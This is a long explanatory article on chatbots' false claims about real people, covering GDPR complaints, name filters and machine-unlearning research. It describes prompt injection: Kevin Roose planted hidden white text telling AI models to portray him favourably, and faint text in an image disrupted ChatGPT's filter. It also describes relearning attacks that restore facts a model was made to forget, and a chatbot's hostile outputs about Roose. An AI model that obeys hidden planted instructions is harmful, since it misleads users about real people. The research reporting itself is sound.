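The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two complaints about false answers. It filed the first in Austria on 29 April 2024, after a public figure asked ChatGPT for his own birthday and, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), repeatedly got wrong answers. The complaint didn't name him, but Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) identifies him as Max Schrems, noyb's founder, who is known for his legal fights with Meta.

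Schrems asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong birth date for him, and according to the complaint, OpenAI replied that this was impossible. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that OpenAI said it could only block certain prompts. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to disclose what data the false date was based on and where that data came from. There may be no such data, since a model can generate a birth date that doesn't appear in its training data.

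Much of the dispute since then has been about which country should handle it. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the Austrian authority tried conciliation in May 2024 and warned that the complaint would go to Ireland if that failed. noyb asked it to keep the case. In September the authority decided that it did not have sole jurisdiction, and in January 2025 the Irish commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit. The log listed no later step, and the case was still pending in late 2025.

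### An invented murder

The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a child murderer. The answer, which noyb (2025) quotes in its complaint to the Norwegian authority, falsely stated that Holmen had killed two sons, aged seven and ten, in December 2020, had tried to kill a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. It also falsely stated that the media had covered the case widely. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But he is from Trondheim, as the answer stated, and he has three sons, two of whom have an age difference similar to that of the two sons in the answer.

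noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing connecting Holmen with a murder, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*. The Decoder could not reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, and noyb published only a screenshot of the false answer. An outsider therefore can't tell whether his earlier messages influenced it. noyb says that it could reconstruct the answer from other accounts, but it has not published evidence of this.

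noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model so that it produces accurate answers about Holmen. It also wants a fine, and temporary limits on OpenAI's use of his data while the investigation continues. OpenAI told Davies, in *OpenAI faces European privacy complaint*, that the complaint relates to a version of ChatGPT without the web search it has since gained. ChatGPT no longer repeats the story, but noyb argues that the model may still contain whatever led to it. Holmen cannot check this from outside, because a model that finds accurate pages about him may answer correctly whatever its weights would produce alone.

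noyb tried to keep this case out of Ireland as well. It argued that OpenAI makes its decisions about ChatGPT in the United States and that its Dublin office mostly employs sales staff. But by June 2025 the Irish commission had become the lead authority, as noyb noted in its log, which still listed the case as pending in early 2026.

### Whether weights contain personal data

OpenAI's duties towards Schrems and Holmen depend partly on whether a model contains personal data. If it does, a person can demand that OpenAI correct or erase the personal data in its weights. If not, the demand applies only to the training text and to what the chatbot writes.

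Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper of July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, because it consists of weights and contains no sentences about anyone. The authority did not regard a model's true statement about a person as proof that the model had stored it. Extracting memorised text might require so much effort that the law would not count the people in it as identifiable. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model. Unlawful training also does not make it unlawful for another company to use the model.

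This argument's weakness is its focus on how a model stores information. A compressed file doesn't contain readable sentences either, but anyone with the right program can recover them. The argument about effort also works better for obscure people than for famous ones. If a plain question is enough, nobody needs a special technique to get facts about Mark Walters, Brian Hood or any politician in the 984-name audit.

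The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators must assess each model separately. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had requested the opinion during its talks with Meta over training on Facebook and Instagram posts. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training text, or that a user could obtain such data through queries, even unintentionally. If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator could order it to delete the data or even the model.

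Under this test, Holmen's hometown might count as personal data in the model if ChatGPT learned it from text about him. The murder story probably would not, because no training text contained it. But ChatGPT's answer relates to Holmen and is false, so he could rely on the accuracy principle even under the Hamburg view. The dispute over the weights matters more for people like Tarrask, whose accusation is in the training text.

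Whether a model contains personal data also matters to organisations that buy AI systems, since they may be processing that data. *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet og statslige dataanvarliges databeskyttelsesretlige forpligtelser*, a legal memo from the Danish state's IT agency, Statens It, has sections on the Board's opinion, Hamburg's view, and the legal effect of personal data in the models behind Microsoft 365 Copilot.

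### "David Mayer"

A company can stop a chatbot from displaying certain text even if it can't correct the underlying model. In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". It would begin an answer, break off when it reached the name, and show an error message. Users soon found the same behaviour with the names of Brian Hood, a whistleblower whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor against whom it had invented an accusation of sexual harassment. ChatGPT also blocked the name of Guido Scorza, then a member of the Italian data protection authority, who said he had used his right to be forgotten.

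OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it restored the name within days. It did not explain why the name was on a list. ChatGPT's replies broke off mid-sentence, which suggests that a separate program checked each reply against the list while the model was still writing. Such a filter blocks the output but leaves the association in the model's weights.

Blocking a name also affects everyone who shares it, as with the blocks on image requests. One David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester, had spent years trying to separate himself from a wanted militant who had used his name as an alias. Nobody has shown that this was why the filter existed, but it would have blocked true answers about the historian. Blocking a public official's name would also remove information that voters have a right to find.

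Outsiders can also exploit a crude filter. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that writing "David Mayer" in faint letters in a picture could interrupt ChatGPT when it read the picture. Someone who wanted to stop ChatGPT from summarising a web page could have put one of the blocked names on it.

A narrower filter could block only answers that combine a name with a particular accusation. A rule covering "Holmen" and "murder" would still allow answers about his job and hometown. But it would have to recognise the accusation when it was paraphrased or written in another language, and it would also block a correct statement that the accusation was false. The company would need to keep a list of the false claims it wanted to block and the people they harmed.

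Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, objects that companies cannot hide false information from users while continuing to process it internally. For Holmen, though, the immediate harm would come from a neighbour reading the answer, and a reliable filter would prevent that. The other option, changing the weights to remove the association, is technically much harder.

### The annulled Italian fine

In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Among other things, the Garante found that OpenAI had begun training on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, and had not told people enough about how it used their data. The case could have led to the first court ruling in Europe on whether training ChatGPT on personal data was lawful.

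The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without ruling on that question. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main European base leads any case that affects several countries. The Garante opened its case in January 2024, before the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base on 15 February. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that were complete by then. The court found no such distinction in the law and held that the Garante should have handed over the case because it had not yet made a final decision.

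The judge relied on an earlier opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which she treated as authoritative while acknowledging that it was soft law, meaning non-binding guidance. The Board had written that a change of base "mainly" raises questions about continuing infringements, and the judge reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only".

After the court published its reasons on 28 May, the law firm ADVANT Nctm observed in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) that the authority's procedural defeat was in practice a defeat on the merits. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stress that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). An appeal was still possible in March, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative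 AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The same analysis notes that no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, but it gives examples of regulators changing companies' practices without a fine. After the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training within weeks. The Irish commission persuaded Meta to pause its training plans for almost a year and took X to court over its use of public posts to train Grok, which X agreed to stop. These changes mostly help people keep their own posts and chats out of training, and do little for someone whose reputation comes from newspaper coverage.

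### Changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information capable of identifying someone would not always count. A developer could have used it to argue that a model's weights fall outside the law. National governments rejected the change in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

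The governments did support a new article on AI. noyb calls it a "digital expropriation" because it would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data to develop or run AI. The text refers to the existing right to object, but noyb argues that this adds nothing, since the right would apply anyway. noyb is campaigning against the change and describes its effects in the broadest terms. If noyb is right, the article would make it much easier for a developer to defend training on old stories about Tarrask. Accuracy is a separate duty, so the article would not by itself justify a false answer about Holmen.

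The European Parliament had not agreed on its position when the governments announced theirs, and the two sides must negotiate before anything becomes law. On 17 November 2026, netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page still described the GDPR changes as planned.

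## Attempts to make a language model forget a person

A regulator that upheld a complaint like Arve Hjalmar Holmen's could order a developer to change the model's weights as well as the chatbot's answers. Retraining a large model from scratch takes weeks and can cost millions of dollars, so researchers have developed cheaper ways to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, which is called unlearning. Erasing a face from an image generator is also a form of unlearning.

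People could want different things from unlearning. Lena Marbrook, the invented councillor, has 80 published sentences about an accusation and 20 about bus routes. She might want a model to forget her entirely, or to forget only the accusation. She might also accept that both belong to her public record and ask only that the model stop leading with the accusation. The main benchmarks measure whether a model has forgotten a person or a fact, but not how it portrays someone whose facts it keeps.

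### Finding out what a model holds

Before a developer can make a model forget a person, they have to find out which facts the model associates with that person. Someone who asks Google to delist a page can send the link, but a model has no list of entries to choose from. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) proposes a way to measure these associations.

Staufer took 243 kinds of fact about people from Wikidata, including occupation, spouse, blood type and "convicted of", and produced more than 5,000 sentence templates that state them in different wordings. For each kind of fact, the dataset has 100 values that belong to other people. The test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the person's true value than to those alternatives.

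Raw probabilities would be misleading, because some values are likely for anybody and a name can hint at a nationality. The score corrects for both. If N(name, value) is the model's penalty for the sentence, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability, then

score = [N("this person", value) − N(name, value)] − average of [N("this person", value) − N(similar name, value)]

The similar names are scrambled versions, such as "Enaj Doe" for Jane Doe. If the sentence giving the occupation as "politician" has a penalty of 12 for "this person", 7 for Lena Marbrook, and an average of 10 for scrambled versions of her name, the score is (12 − 7) − (12 − 10) = 3. With Staufer's equal weighting, the penalty for "this person" cancels out, so the score is 10 − 7. The model has memorised the fact if the true value scores higher than all the alternatives.

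Staufer tested 15 models on five basic facts about 200 people, half with a large presence on Wikipedia and half with a small one. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights had memorised 38.8% of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4% of those about the others. Very small models had memorised little. Beyond a certain size, larger models preferred the right answer by a wider margin, most noticeably for well-known people, but didn't hold more facts.

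These percentages come from a strict count, in which the model must rank the true value first in all eleven wordings of a sentence. If one wording is enough, the figure for the well-known group rises above 80%. This matters to anyone making a request because a developer using the strict count could report that its model doesn't hold a fact that a user could still get by rephrasing the question.

The test covers true facts that can be expressed with Wikidata's properties. A developer could adapt it to a false claim, for example by adding "murder" to the possible values of "convicted of" for Holmen. But no Wikidata property records whether a model makes someone sound untrustworthy.

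### Pushing a sentence out of the model

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. It lowers the probability of each next word in the text to be forgotten, by minimising

average of ln p

where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next word. Suppose one sentence reads "Police arrested Owen Tarrask over the warehouse fire", about the invented manager whom a jury acquitted of arson, and the model gives "fire" a probability of 0.5. Lowering that to 0.05 takes ln p from −0.7 to −3.0, and lowering it to 0.005 takes it to −5.3. The quantity has no minimum, so training goes on changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the word. The same weights help to write everything else. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that a model's general performance soon dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish.

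Their own method, usually called NPO, minimises a different quantity:

(2/β) × average of ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the word, and β is a setting. This quantity can't fall below zero. Each push is 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β) times as large as it would be under gradient ascent. With β = 1 and p₀ = 0.5, this factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 when p has fallen to 0.05, and 0.02 when p has fallen to 0.005. NPO therefore almost stops once the word has become unlikely. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the weights drift in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Researchers often add ordinary training on text that the model should keep.

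Neither formula specifies what the model should write instead, so the model can name the wrong person. In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) used NPO to make a model forget Taylor Swift, then asked which school she attended in Wyomissing. It falsely answered that the actor Taylor Lautner had gone there. After it had forgotten Paris Hilton, it falsely named the singer Paris Bennett as Conrad Hilton's great-granddaughter. These substitutions are harmless, but if the forgotten fact were a conviction, the same kind of mistake would accuse somebody else.

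Some methods specify what the model should say instead. Refusal training teaches it to answer questions about the person with "I do not know the answer" or something similar. Direct preference optimisation trains it to prefer made-up descriptions, and one model trained this way gave Warren Buffett's birth year as 1920 instead of 1930. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and instruct the model in the prompt to behave as if it had never heard of the person.

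Other methods change the model's internal activity, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) describe one called ERUF in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*. They run prompts about the person to be forgotten and prompts about other people through the model, average the activity for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction that represents the person. When the activity points strongly in that direction, ERUF shrinks only that part of it. For example, if the activity were just two numbers and the person's direction were the first coordinate, full suppression would turn (3, 4) into (0, 4). The researchers then train a small set of added weights to reproduce the suppressed behaviour, so that the change lasts without this intervention.

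The hope is that the model processes Tarrask's name in a sentence about him much as it would a stranger's. Gradient ascent and NPO instead act on the specific words in the sentences chosen for removal.

### Two hundred famous people

RWKU, a benchmark by Jin and colleagues, tests methods for making a model forget 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia, such as Stephen King. The researchers gave each method only the person's name and the original model, because developers rarely publish their training text and nobody could find every passage from which a model learned about Stephen King. The model first wrote texts about the person, and most methods then used those texts as the material to forget.

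Forgetting worked better with text the model had written about the person than with the person's Wikipedia page. With gradient ascent, both kinds of text left about the same amount of knowledge about the target, but the model kept more knowledge about related subjects with its own text, scoring 79.0 against 68.1. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model's own text is closer to what it remembers.

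The table shows average scores for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, after the model had forgotten one person at a time. Except in the last column, a score measures how much of the correct answer the model produced. The disguised questions include role-playing, multiple choice, and questions in French, German or Spanish. The related facts concern things connected with the person. A model that has forgotten King should be unable to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film.

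| Method | Fill in the blank | Plain questions | Disguised questions | Related facts (higher is better) | General trivia (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 | 53.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 | 41.2 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Training on made-up facts | 46.3 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 55.2 | 25.8 |
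| Steering internal activity | 29.8 | 33.6 | 37.8 | 42.6 | 17.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 | 48.2 |

No method cleanly removed the model's knowledge of the person. NPO cut knowledge of the target by about two-thirds, but it also cut knowledge of related facts by a fifth. After refusal training, the model declined to answer most direct questions about the person but completed sentences about them almost as well as before, so it had kept the knowledge. The instruction in the prompt produced the most forgetting, but it depends on how well a model follows instructions and had much less effect in Phi-3, a smaller model. Anyone who can change the prompt can also remove the instruction.

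The damage to related facts shows up in single answers. Yahoo paid $5.7 billion for Broadcast.com, which Mark Cuban co-founded. After it was trained to forget Cuban by gradient ascent, the model gave the price as $4.4 billion.

Forgetting several people at once was harder. Gradient ascent began to break the model when the researchers targeted 30 people together, and only refusal training remained stable.

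### Invented authors and actors

Researchers can't know how a model would have answered questions about a real celebrity if it had never read about them. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *TOFU* by inventing 200 authors, each with 20 questions and answers. They trained one copy of a model on all the invented authors and another on all except those to be forgotten. If forgetting succeeds, the first copy should answer like the second.

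The comparison rests on a truth ratio for each question:

average probability of several wrong answers / probability of the right answer, reworded

The probabilities are adjusted for the length of the answer. A model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to the right answer and an average of 0.1 to the wrong ones has a ratio of 0.2, while a model that never learned the answer should have a ratio closer to 1. A statistical test then compares the ratios from the unlearned copy with those from the copy that was never trained on the authors. The test's p-value is called forget quality, and researchers usually accept values above 0.05.

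Mahmood and colleagues report that when the task was to forget 20 of the 200 authors, gradient ascent had a forget quality of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and reduced the model's usefulness on other questions from 0.62 to zero. NPO reached a forget quality of 0.29 and kept usefulness at 0.55. ERUF reached 0.99 and kept the full 0.62, though this comes from a single run. Forget quality is a p-value, so a high score shows that the test could not tell the two models apart, which is weaker than showing that they are the same.

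*FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 1,000 invented actors, 200 each in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. It tests whether a model can forget a whole person, and whether it can forget some facts about a person while keeping others. The second kind of forgetting, such as removing an actor's phone number but keeping their films, is closer to what many people would ask for.

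In the smaller of the two models tested, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, single facts were harder to remove than whole people. The score measures how closely a model's answers match the originals, and a model trained without the material scored about 30. With a method that balances forgetting against staying close to the original model, the smaller model scored 38.1 for whole people and 64.6 for single facts. The 3-billion-weight model scored almost the same on both, at 40.8 and 40.4.

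Refusing to answer can reveal that a model was trained on a person. In the smaller model, refusal training lowered the score for whole people to 0.1, compared with 29.2 for a model never trained on them. The smaller model now gave answers professing ignorance about the forgotten actors in particular, which Savelli and colleagues call a telltale sign that it had been trained on them. For a real person, such a refusal would resemble ChatGPT's error message for "David Mayer".

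The retrained model gave a birth date three years too early for an invented actor called Monica Hughes. This counts as perfect forgetting, because a model that was never trained on the date can only guess it. But Max Schrems complained about the same kind of error, a false date of birth. A model can therefore pass a test of unlearning while its output still breaches the duty of accuracy, unless its developer also trains it to answer that it doesn't know.

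### Recognising a person without the name

A user can ask about someone without typing a name. "The manager tried for burning down his own warehouse" would identify Tarrask to anyone who had read the stories. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), which concerns models that process images as well as text, therefore counts forgetting as successful if the model cannot retrieve, associate or piece together information about the person from words, images or relationships, but keeps its information about other people.

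According to *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), earlier research found that methods meant to remove a whole person often behave as if they were removing single records, and that results depend heavily on the quality of the chosen texts. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) presents a newer method that edits the model so that it gives uncertain or empty answers about a person, such as Jackie Chan, however the user phrases the question.

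Mahmood and colleagues tested the unlearning method ERUF on the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They tried to draw out information about the target using nicknames, descriptions, clues about relationships and pressure to answer. These prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time before unlearning and 20.2% afterwards. With four other methods, the rate after unlearning was between 54% and 75%. Three of the four, including a variant of NPO, left it higher than before unlearning.

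ERUF looks less effective on four singers from RWKU. The score on plain questions fell from 0.74 to 0.36, but the score on fill-in-the-blank questions fell only from 0.79 to 0.60. For Taylor Swift, the fill-in-the-blank score fell from 0.90 to 0.80. The researchers also found that ERUF can suppress knowledge of other musicians they had not targeted.

Mahmood and colleagues also measured internal traces. In Llama with 3 billion weights, the target's name never appeared in the output after unlearning, but at the start of its answers the model gave words associated with the person three times as much probability as it had before unlearning. Someone who checked only the answers would have judged the unlearning a success. The researchers describe their results as a weakening of the model's representation of a person and don't claim complete deletion.

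### Other languages and later training

A model that has been made to forget a person in English may still reveal information about them in Spanish. ERUF's multilingual prompts recovered information 84.5% of the time before unlearning and 32.8% afterward, which was still well above its average for all prompts. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested 174 languages and found that unlearning was as effective in another language as in the original one in fewer than 20% of cases.

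The language used for unlearning greatly affects how much a model forgets in other languages. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), gradient ascent in English or Japanese cut the model's access to the target knowledge to nearly zero in every language tested, while gradient ascent in Arabic left an average score of 0.221 in the others. Scores near zero can partly reflect general damage to the model, so they are not always a good result. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that forgetting carries over better between languages that share a script or a family, and depends on how much of each language the model saw in pretraining. A developer acting on a request from Martin Bernklau, the German court reporter, would do well to unlearn in at least German and English and to test the model in several other languages.

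Collateral damage can also cross languages. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* used NPO to remove knowledge from a model in Arabic only. On knowledge it was supposed to keep, the model then scored 0.596 in Arabic and averaged 0.030 in the other languages.

Knowledge can also return when someone trains the model further. In *Do unlearning methods remove information from language model weights?*, Deeb and Roger trained unlearned models on some of the facts they were meant to forget and then tested them on others. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them. *RepSelect* (2026) describes a similar attack on ten people from RWKU, in which the attacker trains the model on 400 of the 801 passages it was made to forget.

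A developer who updates a model with recent web pages may include a few that repeat the old story. If the original knowledge is only hidden, those pages might be enough to restore it, even without an attacker.

Requests to remove information also keep arriving. When Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to one request after another in *FIT to Forget*, after only 25 requests the model had lost much of what it was meant to keep. Their own method skips repetitive material, chooses a gentler or harsher technique for each request, and changes only the most relevant layers of the network. They report that it preserved the model's general abilities through as many as 300 requests, the most they tested. Google, by comparison, has received an average of 47,000 delisting requests a month, according to figures that Staufer cites.

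### Training again without the documents

Researchers use retraining as the standard for judging unlearning. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines exact unlearning as producing the same distribution of possible models as training from the start without the forgotten data. Passing a finite list of test questions doesn't establish this. Retraining leaves nothing to recover from the removed documents. A developer could also handle thousands of requests at once by applying them to the next model it was going to train anyway.

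But a developer can remove only the documents it finds. Suppose that 90 of Tarrask's 100 stories are about the arrest and trial and 10 are about the acquittal, and that a search finds 60 of them in the same proportions. The next model will be trained on 36 stories about the arrest and trial and four about the acquittal, so nine-tenths of the coverage will still concern the accusation. If the search instead finds all ten acquittal stories and 50 of the others, the remaining 40 will all present him as a suspect, and retraining will have made his portrayal worse.

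Fewer copies in the training text do make a model less likely to reproduce an obscure detail. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models rarely produced a person's email address when it seldom appeared near the name, and were much more accurate when the two often appeared together. So removing most of the pages about a private person may be enough to make a detail hard to extract. Maini and colleagues expect people to use the right to be forgotten mainly for documents that are rare in the training text. They doubt that it is clear what forgetting a former president or a pop star would mean.

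Unlearning changes the model's behaviour directly, so the developer doesn't have to find every page about a person. But the pages that remain can still undo it, because they are available to the next training run and a chatbot with web search can read them while answering. The survey by Xu and colleagues makes this point about retrieval systems, stored conversations and other copies of the information, any of which can bring back what a developer has removed from the weights. A model that had truly forgotten Tarrask could look him up, find a headline about his arrest, and describe him as an arson suspect, with even less knowledge of its own to check the headline against.

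### Keeping the facts and changing the portrayal

These methods are a poor fit for Marbrook's mildest request, that a model keep the accusation but stop leading with it. Suppose the model has a 0.8 probability of starting its description of her with the accusation, and everyone agrees that 0.4 would be fair. Gradient ascent on the accusation sentences would push that probability past 0.4 and on towards zero. NPO would slow down as the probability fell, but it has no target either.

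In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns the proportions of its training text. If 40% of a set of new descriptions of Marbrook began with the accusation, training on them would move the model towards beginning its own descriptions that way 40% of the time. Changing a portrayal is therefore closer to teaching a model than to making it forget. There is indirect evidence that this can work. Shwartz and colleagues weakened the effect of the name "Hillary" through further training, and Waight and colleagues shifted a model's portrayal of China's leaders and institutions. But these studies did not check whether the models still knew the same facts about each person afterwards.

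Editing methods, which replace one association with another, are also a poor fit. They suit facts with a single correct value, such as a birthplace, but "controversial" has no correct replacement, and the slant in Marbrook's case comes from how often the model mentions a true fact.

A proper test could combine existing tools. Researchers would use Staufer's method to confirm that the model still holds the accusation, its outcome and the bus routes. They would collect 200 descriptions of her before and after the change and count how many open with the accusation. Then they would put her name into the sentences of a name-swap test, alongside an anonymous version, to see whether her name still made the model's judgements harsher. They would repeat these steps for her colleagues on the council, since training a model to describe one councillor more gently could easily change how it describes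 all of them.

The hardest part is choosing the target of 0.4. When the goal is forgetting, a model retrained without the documents provides the reference. But retraining on the same pages to correct a portrayal would give 0.8 again, so a person or an institution has to choose the number.

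## Who decides which associations are legitimate

When a model describes Lena Marbrook, the invented councillor, deciding how prominent to make the accusation takes judgement, and people disagree about who should decide. The person described, a government, a chatbot's owner, and the editors of two encyclopaedias each made a similar choice in one of four episodes since 2023.

### Kevin Roose and the hidden text

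In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which also used the name Sydney, declared its love for him. The story spread widely, and Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot. For months afterwards, readers sent Roose screenshots of other chatbots that seemed hostile to him. In his most striking example, which Longreads reprints, a user asked a version of Meta's Llama 3 how it felt about Roose. The model, released more than a year after the column, wrote a rant of several paragraphs that ended with "I hate Kevin Roose."

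Roose argues that the models had learned from the coverage to associate his name with the downfall of a famous chatbot, and so "saw me as a threat". The association fits the way pretraining works, but the replies can be explained without assuming the models felt threatened. Articles about Sydney quote a chatbot pouring out its feelings to Roose, so a model writing a chatbot's reply about him has plenty of emotional text to imitate. The user had also asked for the model's feelings, and readers are less likely to send in screenshots of polite answers.

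Roose then tried to repair his reputation. According to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*, experts advised him to place favourable information on websites that chatbots often use as sources. He also added coded instructions and white text invisible to human visitors to his own site, instructing AI models to portray him favourably. Within days, chatbots were praising him and leaving out the negative coverage unless a user asked for it. Roose acknowledged that this might be a coincidence. But he had also falsely written in the hidden text that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon, and ChatGPT repeated this, adding that it was a joke.

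Roose made up the orphanages for this test, so ChatGPT had almost certainly read his site. The speed of the change also suggests retrieval, since developers don't retrain models within days of an edit to one website. Whatever the models had learned about Sydney presumably stayed in their weights. Asking the same questions with web search turned off would have shown how much of the hostility remained.

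The computer scientist Mark Riedl told Roose in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024) that a text a model memorises is "memorialized" in it. A single hidden paragraph is unlikely to be memorised, because the models Slocum and colleagues trained typically needed thousands of documents to absorb a claim.

Roose had a reasonable grievance, but his method would work equally well for a swindler, or for someone who hid an accusation against a rival. It also favours people with technical skills, and The Decoder notes that the court reporter Martin Bernklau lacked them. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, compares the problem to Google's long cat-and-mouse game with websites that manipulate its rankings. Such manipulation still worked in 2026, when a technology journalist spent 20 minutes inventing a ranking of reporters by how many hot dogs they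 could eat, with himself in first place, and leading chatbots repeated it within a day.

### India's government and Gemini

In February 2024 a user asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Scroll.in's *‘IT Act violation’, says Union minister on Google AI tool’s reply* (2024) quotes Gemini as answering that Modi had been accused of bringing in policies that some experts would call fascist. Gemini said the accusations were based on the Hindu nationalist ideology of his party, the BJP, and its alleged crackdown on dissent and alleged violence against religious minorities. Asked the same question about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Gemini replied that the matter was complex and highly contested. For Donald Trump, it recommended a Google search.

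Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, wrote on 23 February that Gemini's answer about Modi broke a rule against hosting unlawful material, as well as several provisions of the criminal code. Google replied that it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on politics and current events, Outlook India reports. Chandrasekhar answered that unreliability did not exempt the company from the law, according to The Tribune. He also said that Google had apologised to the government, according to the Free Press Journal's *Google Apologizes For AI Misstep, Admits Gemini's Unreliability On PM Modi Query*.

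On 1 March the ministry issued an advisory telling companies to get its explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. Companies also had to warn users about errors, prevent bias and threats to the electoral process, and report back within 15 days. Internet Governance Project (2024) describes industry fears of a new "license-raj", a reference to India's old system of business permits. Chandrasekhar said that startups were exempt, but the advisory did not exempt them. About two weeks later the ministry dropped the permission requirement and asked for labels on unreliable models instead, according to a news summary by the Carnegie Endowment.

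The complaint about unequal treatment had some merit. The three questions were in effect a tiny name-swap test, and the chatbot answered with a list of charges for one leader and a referral to a search engine for another. But Pranesh Prakash, a technology policy expert, pointed out that a chatbot can give opposite answers to the same question at different times, so one answer per name is weak evidence. Kumar and colleagues later tested six models with many pairs of sentences and found balanced associations with Modi.

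The software developer Paul Paras wrote that the more articles link Modi with fascism, the more strongly a model will relate the two. This may well explain the association without assuming malice at Google, but it doesn't show whether the articles were fair.

Google could have ended the inequality by answering all three questions directly or by refusing all three. Refusing is safer for a company that a minister has just accused of a crime. On 12 March Google said it was restricting which election questions Gemini would answer, so voters could get neither criticism of candidates nor replies to that criticism from it.

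The government was a poor judge of this answer because Chandrasekhar served under Modi and a general election was weeks away. The Internet Governance Project also doubts whether the 2021 rules cover AI models, since the rules don't mention them. It adds that Krutrim, a new Indian chatbot, was producing fabricated answers at about the same time and attracted much less attention. If the ministry was concerned about unreliability, it had at least as much reason to act against Krutrim.

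### Elon Musk and Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI publishes the system prompt for its chatbot Grok, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. In February 2025, users noticed a new instruction to ignore all sources that mentioned Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had not asked for approval. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI had reversed the change immediately.

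The instruction told the model which retrieved pages to disregard but didn't change its weights. When the magazine Fortune questioned Grok for the same article, the model's answer was that Musk amplified disinformation. Babuschkin regarded the episode as proof that publishing the prompt works, because outsiders found the problem and the company fixed it. That is a fair point about prompts, but an owner can also change a model through training, which outsiders can't inspect.

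Owners sometimes need this power. Days earlier, xAI had patched Grok after users showed it answering that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Few people would object to that correction, although there too the company was changing what its chatbot wrote about its owner.

By July, Grok's system prompt included an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The instruction applied to everyone the press covers, so it would make a newspaper's opinion of Marbrook count for less. Whether that helped her would depend on what people had posted about her elsewhere.

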